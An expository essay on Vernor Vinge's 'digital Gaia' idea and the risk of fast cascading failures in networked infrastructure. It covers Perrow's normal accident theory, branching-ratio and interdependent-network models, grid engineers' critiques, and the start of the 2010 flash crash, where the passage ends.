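# Digital Gaia and Fast Cascading Failures: From Vinge's Ubiquitous Processors to AI in Infrastructure

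## Vinge's digital Gaia and the volatility he expected

Digital Gaia is a scenario in which the small computers inside everyday objects, once enough of them are networked, become effective enough together to count as a superhuman being. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, described it as one of several routes to what he called the Technological Singularity, the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence. He held that people could neither predict nor understand events after that point. Gaia is the Greek goddess of the earth, and the name suits an intelligence spread through the physical world.

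Vinge also expected physical reality to become as volatile as financial markets, and he sometimes tied this to digital Gaia. The two expectations are easy to confuse because both concern a world full of networked devices. But evidence that such a world would have a mind does little to show that it would be unstable, or the reverse.

### Embedded processors

An embedded processor is a small computer built into another object to sense or control something. In a thermostat, a sensor measures the room's temperature, a chip compares the reading with the setting, and a switch turns the boiler on or off. Internet routers also contain embedded processors, as do the inverters that convert direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Most of them do one narrow job. A thermostat connected to a network can also send data to a distant computer and be controlled by it, so an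 error made far away can have physical effects, such as turning off the boiler.

No single device in Vinge's scenario needs to be clever. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, a talk at that year's Singularity Summit, Vinge (2012) asked his audience to imagine a processor in every human artifact. He guessed, without giving a count, that the world was about five percent of the way there. Each device would store what it is and where it is, and would exchange messages with neighbours a few metres away. Messages could reach any node in the network by passing from neighbour to neighbour. The devices would have sensors and often "effectors", parts that act on the world, such as motors or valves. Free-floating devices would fill the gaps in places with few artifacts.

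Vinge had already proposed the same design as a principle for handling very large amounts of data. In notes for a talk to USENIX, an association of computer-systems specialists, he suggested that reality should be its own database (Vinge, 2005). A warehouse, for example, would query its crates directly instead of relying on a central record that drifts out of date.

### From one sentence to a named path

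The idea began as an aside in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. The paper lists four ways to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Embedded devices are not on the list, but they appear later, where Vinge imagines how the Singularity would look. If networks had spread into embedded systems everywhere, he wrote, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened." He was describing how a runaway in intelligence, whatever its route, would appear if the network already reached ordinary objects, so that they all changed at once. Years later he told Richard Marshall, in an interview for *3:AM Magazine*, that leaving digital Gaia off the list was one of the things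 he would change.

By 2005 it had become a path of its own. The USENIX notes ask what would follow if "fine-grained distributed systems" were aggressively successful, and answer that the physical world awakes. In June 2008 came Vinge (2008), in *Signs of the singularity*, an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, with five scenarios that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduced:

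- Artificial intelligence: people build superhuman intelligence in computers.
- Intelligence amplification: interfaces between people and computers raise human intelligence.
- Biomedical: people improve the working of their own brains.
- Internet: humanity, with its networks, computers and databases, becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.
- Digital Gaia: the network of embedded microprocessors becomes effective enough to count as one.

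The last two are worded almost identically, but only the Internet scenario includes people. This partly explains why Vinge felt so differently about them. In the 2012 talk he saw a good chance that humans plus the Internet would succeed before the other routes. He welcomed this because he thought a profoundly human first mover could safely guide what came after, a role people would not have in digital Gaia.

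Vinge (2010), in notes for a talk at a conference on applied AI, defined digital Gaia as the extreme ubiquity of networked sensors, effectors and logic, both free-standing and embedded "in ourselves and all our artifacts", and called it a clear-cut, credible path to the Singularity. Critics mocked the Singularity as a religious apocalypse for nerds, and Vinge answered that if digital Gaia resembled any religion it was animism, the belief that objects and places have spirits. He also remarked that many of the researchers working on the various paths did not know they were part of the enterprise. This seems especially apt for digital Gaia, since an engineer who puts a radio in a light switch is trying to make a better light switch.

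In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, a transcript of a 2012 podcast interview, Vinge called digital Gaia "a sort of internet under the internet" and "certainly the most alien" of the possibilities. He said it was also, in some ways, the one that made him most nervous, because much of people's common sense about the world would stop being valid if the world woke up. In *The Singularity and schools*, he told the education writer John Moravec that it was probably the weirdest possibility and that the networking of embedded microprocessors was advancing very fast.

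### What would count as waking

Vinge used two standards for calling a network a mind. Under his 2008 definition, a network qualifies if it performs well enough to be considered a superhuman being, whether or not it has any experiences. But he told Marshall that reality "wakes up", which sounds like awareness. He gave no test for either standard. When Marshall asked how anyone would notice a Singularity, Vinge gave examples for intelligence amplification and artificial intelligence but none for digital Gaia. In the first example, you wake one morning and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, is as obvious as balancing a cheque book.

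Vinge also did not assume that consciousness would emerge merely from more processing power and bigger networks. When Mike Godwin raised this common assumption in the Reason interview *Superhuman Imagination*, Vinge said that human genius would probably have to "connect the parts" the first time, even if the connections only set the stage for later growth. This fits awkwardly with his own scenario, because nobody designs the world's thermostats, locks and inverters as one system, so it is hard to say whose genius would connect them.

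IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), the issue that carried his essay, also contained a reason for doubt. In it, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi argued that consciousness depends on integrated information, the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Their example is the sensor chip of a one-megapixel camera. If each of its million light detectors can be on or off, the chip can record 2 to the power of one million different patterns. But the chip as a whole integrates no information, because each detector works alone and nothing would be lost if the chip were cut into a million pieces. A brain's parts constantly affect one another, and separating them does great damage. On their account, integrated information is high where parts are both specialised and densely interconnected, and low where a system consists of nearly independent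 modules.

A billion thermostats that never influence one another would score zero, like the camera chip. Devices that exchange messages would score above zero, but nobody knows by how much because, as Tononi conceded, the measure can only be calculated for very simple systems. The theory is also contested among neuroscientists. It concerns consciousness, while Vinge's 2008 wording requires only effectiveness, so a network could score zero and still fit his description. If the argument is right, the number of devices alone does not show whether a network is a mind.

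Vinge's 1993 essay also considers a possible future in which nothing ever "wakes up". Engineers cannot automate the design work that ever better chips require, so hardware performance levels off and people are left with some very powerful machines. He thought such an age would probably look golden but would also be the end of progress, and he described no instability in it.

### A world like a financial market

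Vinge made the remark about volatility in an interview with the science-fiction site io9, around the time his novel *The Children of the Sky* came out in 2011. The text is in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*. Asked whether he now imagined the Singularity differently than he had in the 1990s, Vinge said he thought the world was heading for a state where "physical reality has the same volatility as financial markets". He did not mention digital Gaia in his answer.

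He then said this could help people live together, because economics already makes people willing to trust unrelated strangers thousands of miles away. A further step, he said, would be friendship between different species. The interview moved on before he explained how volatility leads to trust. He was most likely thinking of markets as a whole, where the same dealings that make prices swing also connect distant people.

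In the 2012 talk, Vinge did connect the idea to digital Gaia by name. He held up a pen and noted that everyone has a good idea of what happens when he lets go of it. Everyone also knows that the doors at the back of the room are still there, whether or not they are locked. People rely on this kind of predictability to get through the day. He said he had "the conviction and the fear" that in the world of digital Gaia, reality would have all the stability people associate with financial markets. He added that people would start gaming such a world, and that it was pretty evidently dangerous. In the discussion afterwards, he said that of the threats along the different paths, digital Gaia currently scared him the most. He said he had no opinion about how to cure the financial markets, and even less of one about how to deal with digital Gaia.

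Vinge left the mechanism mostly implicit, but one can fill it in without assuming that the network is a mind. Unlike the fall of a pen, a share price depends on what traders do and on what they expect each other to do, so it can move sharply when nothing outside the market has changed. A networked lock makes a door behave more like the share price. Whether the door opens then depends on the lock's software, on messages from other devices, and on whoever has found a way to exploit either, so its behaviour can change as quickly as a message travels.

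The market comparison has two weaknesses. First, markets already contain human minds, and much of their instability comes from traders trying to outguess one another. Vinge's word "gaming" suggests that he expected people to be at work in the volatile world too. The comparison therefore makes it plausible that a system can be unstable without any new, superhuman mind, but it does not show that simple devices reacting to one another would be enough. Second, volatility in finance has a definite meaning (how widely prices vary over a given time), while Vinge gave no equivalent for doors and pens. His remark is a conjecture, and testing it requires more concrete evidence, such as whether faults in networked devices have spread, how quickly, and with what physical effects.

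Digital Gaia scared Vinge more than any other path to the Singularity, but he had told *Reason* that nuclear war between states was the most likely existential threat. When the online magazine *Edge* asked in 2013 what people should be worried about, Vinge (2013), in *MADness*, again chose war between great nations.

### Chips, software and the limb

In his 2005 USENIX talk, Vinge gave a warning about embedded devices that has nothing to do with minds. The first of his several scenarios for the future of computing was "The Machines Stop", in which computer hardware improves exponentially and then collapses, leaving no computers. He asked how that could happen.

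One candidate was "the mother of all software failures". Vinge wrote that faulty software and deliberate attacks on it would cause enormous disruptions of service. But his intuition, as he called it, was that software would not cause a complete failure as long as the world ran on many different programs. The reasoning is that a bug in one program stops the machines that run it and leaves the others working. This protection lasts only as long as the variety does, and it does not prevent partial failures. The record of software monoculture, the wide reliance on the same product, bears on whether the variety has lasted.

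The other candidate, semiconductor technology, worried him more, and he called it "the single failure point". Chips are in nearly everything, and certain parts of them are the same everywhere, so running different software doesn't help if the chips fail. The obvious threat was an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics over a wide area, but he insisted that the problem was one of principle and did not depend on that example.

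He thought people were badly placed to see this, because they happily ignore a catastrophic risk that nobody can quantify when the behaviour that carries it brings growing benefits. His main example was embedded microcontrollers, which make most ordinary goods "cheap as dirt" and could raise living standards far above those of the past, but also put everyone "way out on a limb". He suggested two modest remedies. Society should encourage hobbyists who work without semiconductors, because they might save civilization even if they would not save many lives in absolute numbers. Experts should discuss the known threats without first deciding that such a useful technology cannot be seriously dangerous. Vinge returned to the theme in *The Children of the Sky*, where the protagonist supplies a medieval species with telephones that all rely on her one spaceship. He pointed out to io9 that this creates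 a single point of failure.

In the same notes, Vinge expected programmers on the largest projects to give up on full specifications and turn to something closer to evolution or training. The resulting programs would waste computing resources on a scale that would astonish the programmers of 2005, and the source of the waste would be harder to find. He raised the question of "trusting life-critical applications" to such programs but did not answer it. This bears on the instability claim because if nobody can trace why a program wastes resources, it may be equally hard to trace why it failed.

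### Slammer and the speed of a takeoff

Vinge thought a Singularity might arrive through either a soft takeoff, lasting years, or a hard takeoff. At the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005, he said a hard takeoff may take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, more like an avalanche or an earthquake than a social change (Vinge, 2005). He listed ways one might start, including an innocent experiment and a military arms race, and found it very hard to be optimistic about any of them. He was still worried in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, an interview with John Ottinger (2011), where he called the paths with a very quick transition "probably dangerous".

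Vinge did not always associate Digital Gaia with a fast takeoff. In his USENIX notes, he used the distributed scenario to illustrate a soft takeoff, with time to plan and even to build good feeling with the new entities. By the time he spoke to Marshall, he singled out only the Internet path as a plausible soft takeoff and said the others might be soft or hard.

In his 2008 essay, Vinge explains why he thought a hard takeoff was possible. He imagined a research group trying variations on its theory until one experiment succeeds and transforms the world within hours. As Gizmodo quotes him, he based this partly on "the known potential of rapid malcode", pointing to the Slammer worm, a self-copying program that spread rapidly across the internet in 2003. He also drew an analogy with early humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. Systems as far beyond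 humans as humans are beyond other animals might bring a similar runaway.

The Slammer worm is weak support for the conclusion Vinge drew from it. It spread very fast, but the program itself never became more capable. It shows that a change can reach a great many of the world's computers before anyone can respond, and a superhuman program could presumably spread the same way. But it isn't evidence about whether any program could become superhuman within hours. The analogy with early humans at least concerns intelligence, but it compares rates between species and cannot fix a timetable in hours. Slammer is better evidence for Vinge's other claim, since it was a small, mindless piece of code that caused widespread trouble at a speed no human could match.

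### Collapse without a Singularity

Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is set thousands of years after hardware and software stopped improving, in a future where machine intelligence never emerges. People rely on code inherited over thousands of years, and programming has become a kind of archaeology. In his 2005 talks, Vinge used the novel to illustrate what he called Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law. Moore's Law is the observation that the power of computer chips doubles every couple of years. The counterpoint is that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power therefore adds the same fixed amount to what software can achieve, so decades of exponential growth in chips produce slow, steady gains. He expected the symptoms to include bloated programs, failures of enormous software projects and perhaps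 a limit to the complexity that programmers can manage.

That future is stagnant and unsafe. Vinge told Lightspeed that the background to the novel was the thinking in his talk "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?". Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar travel, reports that the most plausible scenario in that talk may be "The Wheel of Time", in which civilization goes through mega-disasters. The novel is set in the Slow Zone, a region of his imaginary galaxy where superhuman intelligence is impossible, and he told io9 that "collapse happens a lot" there. He added that in reality we are probably all in the Slow Zone.

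Vinge could imagine societies collapsing even if machines never woke up. In his novels this takes centuries, but he expected trouble to come much faster in a world of networked devices. Can devices that have no minds and only follow orders from ordinary people and programs make physical systems swing and fail as quickly as a market does?

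## What tight coupling and cascading failure mean

Operators were losing control of machines long before household devices were networked. The best-known theory of how this happens comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow. In 1979 he took on a paper about that year's accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. He then published *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999), a study of chemical plants, ships, aircraft, dams, spacecraft and other risky systems. He traced some of their worst accidents to two properties of the whole system, tight coupling and interactive complexity, and gave much less weight to broken parts or operator error.

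### Coupling and complexity

In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others because there is little slack, delay or substitution between them. In Perrow's account, the process in such a system cannot wait, its steps must follow a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. Spare supplies, equipment and people are scarce, and buffers must be designed in advance because staff cannot improvise them in time. A chemical plant is tightly coupled because its reactions are almost instantaneous and cannot be paused, while a university is not, since a missed lecture can move to next week.

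Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee and cannot quickly see. Perrow contrasted this with linear interactions, which follow the expected order or are at least obvious. For example, nobody plans for a crane's cable to snap above a boiler, but the crane operator knows what will happen next. He added that linear interactions predominate in every system, so complexity is a matter of degree.

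One of his cases is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck while travelling up the Mississippi near New Orleans. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place. The impact was very slight, but it tore a gash where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and ran through the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated into an explosive gas and caught fire. Nobody was watching for this because the ship's design included no connection between the oil tank and the engine room. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions and withdrew, believing that explosive gas lay behind it. The explosions had come from three used gas cylinders stored there.

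Perrow's argument that such accidents are inevitable starts from the fact that parts sometimes fail. Designers can guard against each single failure with a backup. SINTEF's *Organisational Accidents and Resilience Organisations*, a review of accident theories from a Norwegian research institute, explains that they cannot do the same for combinations of failures because there are far too many. A system with 1,000 parts can have 1,000 single failures but more than 166 million combinations of three. In an interactively complex system, some of these combinations will have effects that nobody foresaw. Staff usually have time to work out what is going on and contain it if the coupling is loose, but if it is tight, the trouble spreads before they understand it, and their actions in the meantime may make it worse.

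Perrow called accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though he allowed that they might be rare. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. In the later essay *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserved the term for accidents in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. By that standard, neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident. The utility that ran Fukushima eventually admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and Perrow blamed the disaster on bad management. He thought complexity and coupling contributed to it but did not cause it.

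### Safeguards and control

Perrow argued that adding safety devices to guard against unforeseen failures can cause new ones, because each device is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. He drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that common-mode failures, in which several components fail together, came from added complexity in designs, which engineers had often introduced to prevent such failures. On one of the Ranger moon probes, for example, a short in a testing circuit drained the power supply before the craft arrived.

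His strangest example comes from NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. Its equipment continually sent command posts a message to confirm that the line was open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. When a 46-cent chip failed, the zero became a 2, and this routine check, meant to make the system more dependable, set off a false alarm. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD knew within three minutes that the alarm was false because its satellites and radars had detected nothing, but its staff had no screen that showed what their own equipment was sending out.

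Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a critique by safety engineers and management researchers, agree with Perrow that backups do not always make a system safer. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second rubber seal behind the first in its booster rocket, but the failure of the first led the second to fail, and having a spare had encouraged managers to launch in cold weather. They disagree that making a system safer always makes it more complex. Engineers can also remove a hazard, for instance by choosing a less dangerous material, which may make the system simpler.

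Perrow also thought that such systems need two kinds of control that no organisation can combine. Unforeseen interactions call for decentralised control, because the staff closest to the trouble have to investigate and improvise. Tight coupling calls for centralised control, because a fast-moving disturbance leaves time only for a coordinated, rehearsed response. He advised reducing the complexity or loosening the coupling, and abandoning a system with catastrophic potential if neither was possible. He put large nuclear power stations and strategic nuclear weapons in that class. In his 2012 essay, he favoured modular designs, in which a failure stays inside one module.

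This dilemma assumes that an organisation runs the system. The devices in Vinge's scenario belong to millions of owners and come from many manufacturers, so it is unclear who would centralise control or who would improvise.

### The replies to Perrow

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others replied by studying organisations that handled dangerous technology with very few accidents. Their school became known as high reliability theory, and its papers include La Porte and Paula Consolini's "Working in Practice but Not in Theory". Their favourite example was the aircraft carrier. According to their figures, as quoted by SINTEF, a six-month deployment typically included more than 10,000 landings without an accident, and two aircraft touched on deck about once in 7,000 moves.

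The researchers credited the way the crews worked. Members had overlapping tasks and could watch each other, so someone usually caught a mistake at once. In quiet periods the ship kept its formal chain of command, but at peak load authority passed to whoever knew most, whatever their rank. Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, thought that a shared culture could replace central orders, because people who have absorbed the same stories and habits will make compatible decisions on their own. If he was right, an organisation can be centralised and decentralised at once, which would resolve Perrow's dilemma.

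Leveson and colleagues doubt that these organisations tested Perrow's theory. Air traffic control, another of the school's favourite examples, is safe in their view because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors with few interactions between them, and they keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. The researchers studied the carriers in peacetime, when aircraft had many ways to delay or divert. On this reading, the good safety record is evidence that slack is valuable. The crews' methods can also carry over to automated networks only so far, because a sailor can catch a colleague's error only if he has time to notice it and shout before it does its damage.

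The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools using the history of American nuclear weapons, including their handling during the Cuban missile crisis, and collected a long series of near misses. His work did not settle the debate. Leveson and colleagues, who cite him among the sources for Perrow's side, point out that his cases can be read as evidence either that the world has been lucky or that the defences held well.

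A more basic complaint is that the theory cannot be tested. Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that it applies to only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. SINTEF reports the wider objection that "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling" are too vague to test against evidence. Leveson and colleagues add that several of the industries Perrow considered dangerous have excellent safety records: commercial aircraft rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Perrow could answer that he never claimed such accidents were frequent, but if a long safe record does not count against the theory, it is hard to see what would. He admitted in a footnote that he might have judged an industry's coupling partly from how often it had accidents, and he saw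 no way to avoid "this possible circularity".

The critics propose classifying particular designs by their actual features instead of classifying whole industries. This version of the theory is modest but usable. For example, a thermostat that falls back on its last schedule when it loses contact with its maker's server is more loosely coupled than one that turns the boiler off, though the two may look identical.

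### Four patterns

Strictly speaking, a cascade is a sequence in which each failure or reaction causes further ones, but people also use the word for almost any large, fast failure. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review by physicists, separates models in which failed parts shift their load onto others, models in which parts depend directly on one another, and models in which a part fails once too few of its neighbours still work. A slightly different division is more useful for real events because it identifies what has to be interrupted.

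- Feedback among reacting parts: each part responds to a common signal, such as a price, and the responses move the signal further. Nothing needs to break. The trading programs in the flash crash of 2010 belong here.
- Spread from part to part: a failed part makes others fail, and these do the same in turn. The Slammer worm spread like this.
- Common-cause failure: one fault reaches many parts separately, and none of them harms the others. The faulty file that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024 crashed computers in this way.
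- Failure along a chain of dependence: a part stops supplying something that the next part needs, as when a water pump loses its electricity.

Two hypothetical interventions help distinguish these kinds of failure. If someone cut all contact between the affected parts after the trouble began, feedback and spread would stop, but a common-cause failure would continue because each part already carries the fault. If someone instead repaired the part that failed first, later parts in a chain of dependence could usually start again, but the other machines infected by a worm would stay infected.

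A bank run is mostly feedback. A bank lends out most of what its depositors put in, so it cannot repay everyone at once. A depositor who sees a queue has good reason to join it, which lengthens the queue and gives the next depositor more reason to join. This can happen even to a bank that was sound that morning. Bank failures can involve other patterns too. The rumour that started the queue passes from person to person. A firm that keeps its payroll at the bank cannot pay its staff, which is a failure of dependence. If ten banks hold the same bad loans, they can fail together without anyone queuing, which is a common cause. Perrow's essay describes the 2008 crisis as one in which many firms held large amounts of subprime mortgages and tight coupling then let the failures cascade.

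A forest fire grows mostly by spread, as each burning tree ignites its neighbours. Trees have no expectations, so a fire has no equivalent of the depositor who withdraws money because others might. A lightning storm that ignites a hundred separate trees is a common cause. A drought is a common condition that makes spread easier without igniting anything. A large fire can also draw in air that makes it burn harder, which is feedback.

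The patterns describe mechanisms, and a single disaster may contain several, but the distinction matters because the remedies differ. A firebreak stops spread but doesn't help when ten banks hold the same loans. Variety protects against a common cause, which is why Vinge thought that software alone would not stop every computer. A reserve supply helps when failure passes along a chain of dependence. The usual remedy for feedback is a pause, such as a halt in withdrawals or trading.

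### The branching ratio and the speed of a cascade

The most important number for how far failures spread is the branching ratio, R, which is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure causes R others on average, those cause R², and so on, so the expected total is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …. If R is below 1, this sum is finite and equals 1/(1 − R). With R = 0.5, the expected total is 2 failures, counting the original. Raising R only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.99, increases the expected total from 10 to 100.

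Incident sizes also vary widely around the average. Suppose each failed machine has a 49.5 percent chance of bringing down two others and otherwise brings down none, so that R is 0.99. Just over half of all incidents then end with the first machine. The average is still 100 failed machines because a few incidents are enormous. An operator who has seen only a handful of incidents could easily conclude that the system is safe.

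When R is above 1 the sum has no limit, and the cascade can grow until nothing is left to fail. With R = 2 the numbers of new failures are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total passes a million after about 20 steps. (This assumes that R stays at 2. In a real network it falls as working machines become scarce.) A million machines fail in 20 seconds if each step takes a second, and in 20 hours if each step takes an hour. After ten steps only about 2,000 machines have failed, or 0.2 percent of the million. Someone who notices at that point has ten seconds left in the fast case and ten hours in the slow one, which is enough time to call colleagues and disconnect machines.

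We can define a machine-speed event as one that does its main damage before a person can understand it and act. Of Perrow's two properties, tight coupling shortens the time in which the damage happens. Interactive complexity lengthens the time people need, since he observed that the interactions in a normal accident are usually incomprehensible "for some critical period of time". An event that is baffling enough can therefore be a machine-speed event without being especially fast.

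A large failure also need not be a cascade. If a faulty update makes a million machines fail at once, none of them has brought down another, so the branching ratio is zero. A low branching ratio is therefore reassuring only about failures spreading between machines.

### Two networks that depend on each other

Failures that spread between systems become more dangerous when the systems depend on each other. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues built a mathematical model of this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (*Nature*, 2010), motivated by the blackout that affected much of Italy on 28 September 2003. By their account, the shutdown of power stations disabled parts of an internet communication network, which in turn caused more power stations to break down.

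The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Within each network, links join nodes at random, with an average of k links per node. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and the two depend on each other, so if either stops, both stop. A node also works only while it belongs to its network's giant component, the one cluster that still connects a sizeable share of all the nodes.

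The calculation begins by removing nodes from A at random, leaving a fraction p. The removed nodes' partners in B fail too. Network A breaks into clusters, and the nodes outside its giant component fail, along with their partners in B. Because B's nodes are linked differently, these losses cut off other nodes in B, whose partners in A then fail. This continues back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

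The fraction of nodes that still work at the end, P, satisfies

P = p × (1 − exp(−kP))²

To keep working, a node must survive the initial removal, which has probability p, and have at least one link to the working cluster in its own network. It has k links on average, and each leads to a working node with probability P, so the expected number of such links is kP. In a random network of this type, the chance of having none is exp(−kP), so the chance of having at least one is 1 − exp(−kP). This factor is squared because the node's partner must also have such a link in the other network. For a single network, the factor is not squared.

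A single network keeps a giant component as long as p is above 1/k. This is the branching ratio again. From a working node one can reach, on average, pk further working nodes, and if pk is below 1 the paths soon die out and the network is in fragments. For two interdependent networks the threshold is 2.4554/k. With k = 4, the thresholds are 0.25 and about 0.61, so a single network withstands the random loss of nearly 75 percent of its nodes, but the pair fails after losing about 39 percent. Solving the equations for k = 4 gives these figures:

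| Nodes removed at the start | Still working: one network alone | Still working: two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 74% | 2% | 0% |

The pair fails abruptly, which is more alarming than the threshold itself. A single network shrinks gradually to nothing, but the pair still has about 31 percent of its nodes working at the threshold, and then a tiny further loss leaves none. Someone who watched only the number of working nodes would get little warning. Adding networks makes the system more fragile. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) showed in *Robustness of a Network of Networks* that for n interdependent networks the square becomes an nth power. With three networks and k = 4, the threshold is about 0.77, so losing about 23 percent of the nodes in one network brings down all three.

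Hubs, which are nodes with very many links, hold a single network together when nodes fail at random. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs lose this protective value when two networks depend on each other, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it.

The model gives the number of stages in a collapse but not the length of a stage, which could be a millisecond or a day. An earlier version of the work, Buldyrev and colleagues (2009), showed that collapses just past the threshold take the most stages. Valdez and colleagues describe a long plateau in which the damage grows slowly before it accelerates. They suggest that a small effort during the plateau could stop the cascade, but whether anyone could make that effort in time depends on how long each stage lasts.

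### What power engineers objected

Engineers who study electricity grids had doubts about this style of modelling, in which only the pattern of connections matters. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010), published around the same time as the *Nature* paper, criticised models of single grids, but its physical point also applies to the *Nature* paper's model. When a power line fails, its current redistributes over all the available paths according to the laws of electricity, rather than moving to the nearest line, and may overload a line far away.

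Researchers simulated random failures and deliberate attacks on a standard test grid and on 40 areas of the grid in the eastern United States. For each run, they measured how much connectivity the network lost and used a model of electrical flow to estimate the size of the blackout. The correlation between the two was only 0.48 across all simulations and 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut less than 10 percent of the connections produced very large blackouts. Knocking out the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72 percent of the load on average, compared with 20 percent for ten random nodes. A model without electrical flow may therefore as easily miss a dangerous weakness as predict one that doesn't exist.

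Korkali, Veneman and colleagues tested the interdependent model in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014; final version in *Scientific Reports*, 2017). They used data on the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes, joined a share of the nodes to a communication network, and removed 5 percent of the nodes at random. In a version of the Buldyrev model, every extra connection between the two networks made the failures worse. They then added electrical flow and, as in a real grid, had the communication network report overloads to a control centre, which could cut supply or demand before more lines failed. More connections now made the grid safer, both when the communication equipment had reliable batteries and when it could fail along with the local power supply.

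Korkali and colleagues found that more connections did more harm in only one case, when a generator or customer shut down the moment its communication node failed. Buldyrev and colleagues had assumed a similar rule for every node. Korkali and colleagues consider it unrealistic because control systems normally have battery backup, which loosens the coupling in Perrow's terms, and because industry standards aim to keep a failure in one network from reaching the other.

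*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that, in networks derived from real power grids, a few connections between two grids cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by up to 70 percent, because the neighbour could absorb some of the extra load. With too many connections, cascades could spread in from the neighbour.

The physicists claim little more than the engineers accept. The review by Valdez and colleagues, which Buldyrev co-wrote, describes these models as simplified and says they demonstrate possible mechanisms but cannot make precise predictions for a particular system. The *Nature* paper therefore establishes that mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into a sudden collapse, but not that the power grid and the internet are near the threshold for one.

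The engineers' more comforting result is also limited, because it comes from simulations of random failures in which the control centre always works out the best response to the measurements it receives. Korkali and colleagues mention that automation may let a cyberattack reach more critical components, but their simulations include no attacker and no controller that issues the wrong command.

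## Trading programs reacting to one another: the flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss in about 15 minutes. No news explained the fall or the recovery. This flash crash is the best-known case of feedback among trading programs. Vinge had this kind of market in mind when he worried about a volatile physical world.

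Most later work starts from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint study by staff at two American agencies, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares.

### The afternoon of 6 May

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Each contract was worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, or about $55,000 that day. Investors who fear a fall can keep their shares and sell E-minis, which makes money if the index drops. Traders can also buy and sell SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the index and trades like a share. Because SPY and the E-mini follow the same index, traders called arbitrageurs can profit from any gap between the two prices by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive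 one. Their trades keep the prices close together.

Investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the buy orders waiting in the E-mini had shrunk to less than half of their morning level. At 2:32 the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had once spent more than five hours on a sale of this size, using both human traders and programs that took account of price and time.

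The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any time. Arbitrageurs also bought, and sold SPY or individual shares at the same moment, which spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, and the E-mini lost some 3 percent. They then traded mostly with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7 percent in those seconds. The staffs of the two agencies compared this trading to a game of hot potato.

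By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the CME then stopped trading for five seconds. The CME had designed it to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The exchange's computer pauses the market if the waiting stop orders would move the E-mini more than six index points, or about half a percent. Traders can enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but not trade, and the market reopens with an auction. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

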